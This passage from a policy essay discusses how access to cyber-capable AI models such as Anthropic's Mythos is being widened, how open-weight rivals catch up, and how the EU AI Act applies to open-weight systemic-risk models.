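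Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme grew in June from about 50 organisations to about 200, with new members from over 15 countries and sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*, the new members reportedly included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

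Two hundred organisations are few compared with the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would need such tools. Jim Sherlock, of the security company ProCircular, told SC Media that everyone else was "still outside the club". The programme reaches further than the number suggests, because a fix from one browser maker protects everyone who installs it. But the programme doesn't help organisations that wrote their own software or connected old systems in unusual ways, because no partner will search those.

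Anthropic has since offered wider access through its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), whose Defense Access tier covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work Hugging Face needed to do. Individuals can apply with an identity document, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A company that applied only after a break-in would wait longer than Hugging Face's whole analysis took, but one that had applied beforehand could start at once. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, which is a drawback when the data include stolen credentials. Contractors who do security work for clients also need separate approval, and small organisations often depend on them.

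Defenders can also lose access to a closed model, as they did for a time under the US export order of June 2026. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a protest organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. BetaKit describes a similar worry in Canada, whose government gained access to Mythos Preview but still depended on the will of an American company. No company or government can switch off an open-weight model that defenders have already downloaded.

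Early access gives defenders an advantage only while attackers lack an equal model. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building some kinds of exploit. In the example, once attackers also find 90% of the flaws, the risk rises from 40% to 61%, the same as under an open release. If defenders have by then moved to a closed model that finds 99%, the risk falls to 9% instead. Vetted access can therefore still give defenders an advantage after an open model catches up with a particular closed one, but only if defenders keep getting better models first and their fixes keep reaching users.

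Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models from attackers is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing systems. Attackers get these models soon enough that this is good advice for the long run, but a few months' lead is still worth keeping, because securing systems takes time.

### Rules that assume control

Regulators could require precautions before anyone publishes a model, but many familiar ones work only if the developer still controls the model afterwards. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, makes this argument about the EU's AI Act and a draft of its accompanying Code of Practice. Developers can't limit or monitor the use of private copies, and protecting weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them. Tse and colleagues found the same problem in their own earlier framework for developers,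 which relied on checking users' identities and filtering requests. They now put more of the effort into training, before release.

The Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. It is therefore narrower than De Gregorio suggested in warning that risky models might escape scrutiny if regulators read "open-source" loosely. De Gregorio also expected few open-weight models to qualify if regulators read the term strictly. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that developers of systemic-risk models must test them for misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyber threats, even if they publish them under an open licence. Developers of open models can do the testing before release as well as anyone, but they will learn of later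 incidents only if somebody reports them.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Act's duties on general-purpose models still apply, although a law that took effect in July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of them it asked how developers monitor models already on the market, a question that developers of open weights can answer only in part.

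Open weights make it easier for regulators to test models. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that the European Commission's research centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure machines, without negotiating special access with their developers. ENISA is also testing several.

Governments could also wait for clear evidence of serious harm before restricting open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* recommends this for hacking, arguing that the benefits of openness deserve a trial. It predicts that governments would ban the models after billions of dollars in damage, long before attacks made the internet unusable. A ban then could prevent the next release, but attackers would still have the models that caused the damage.
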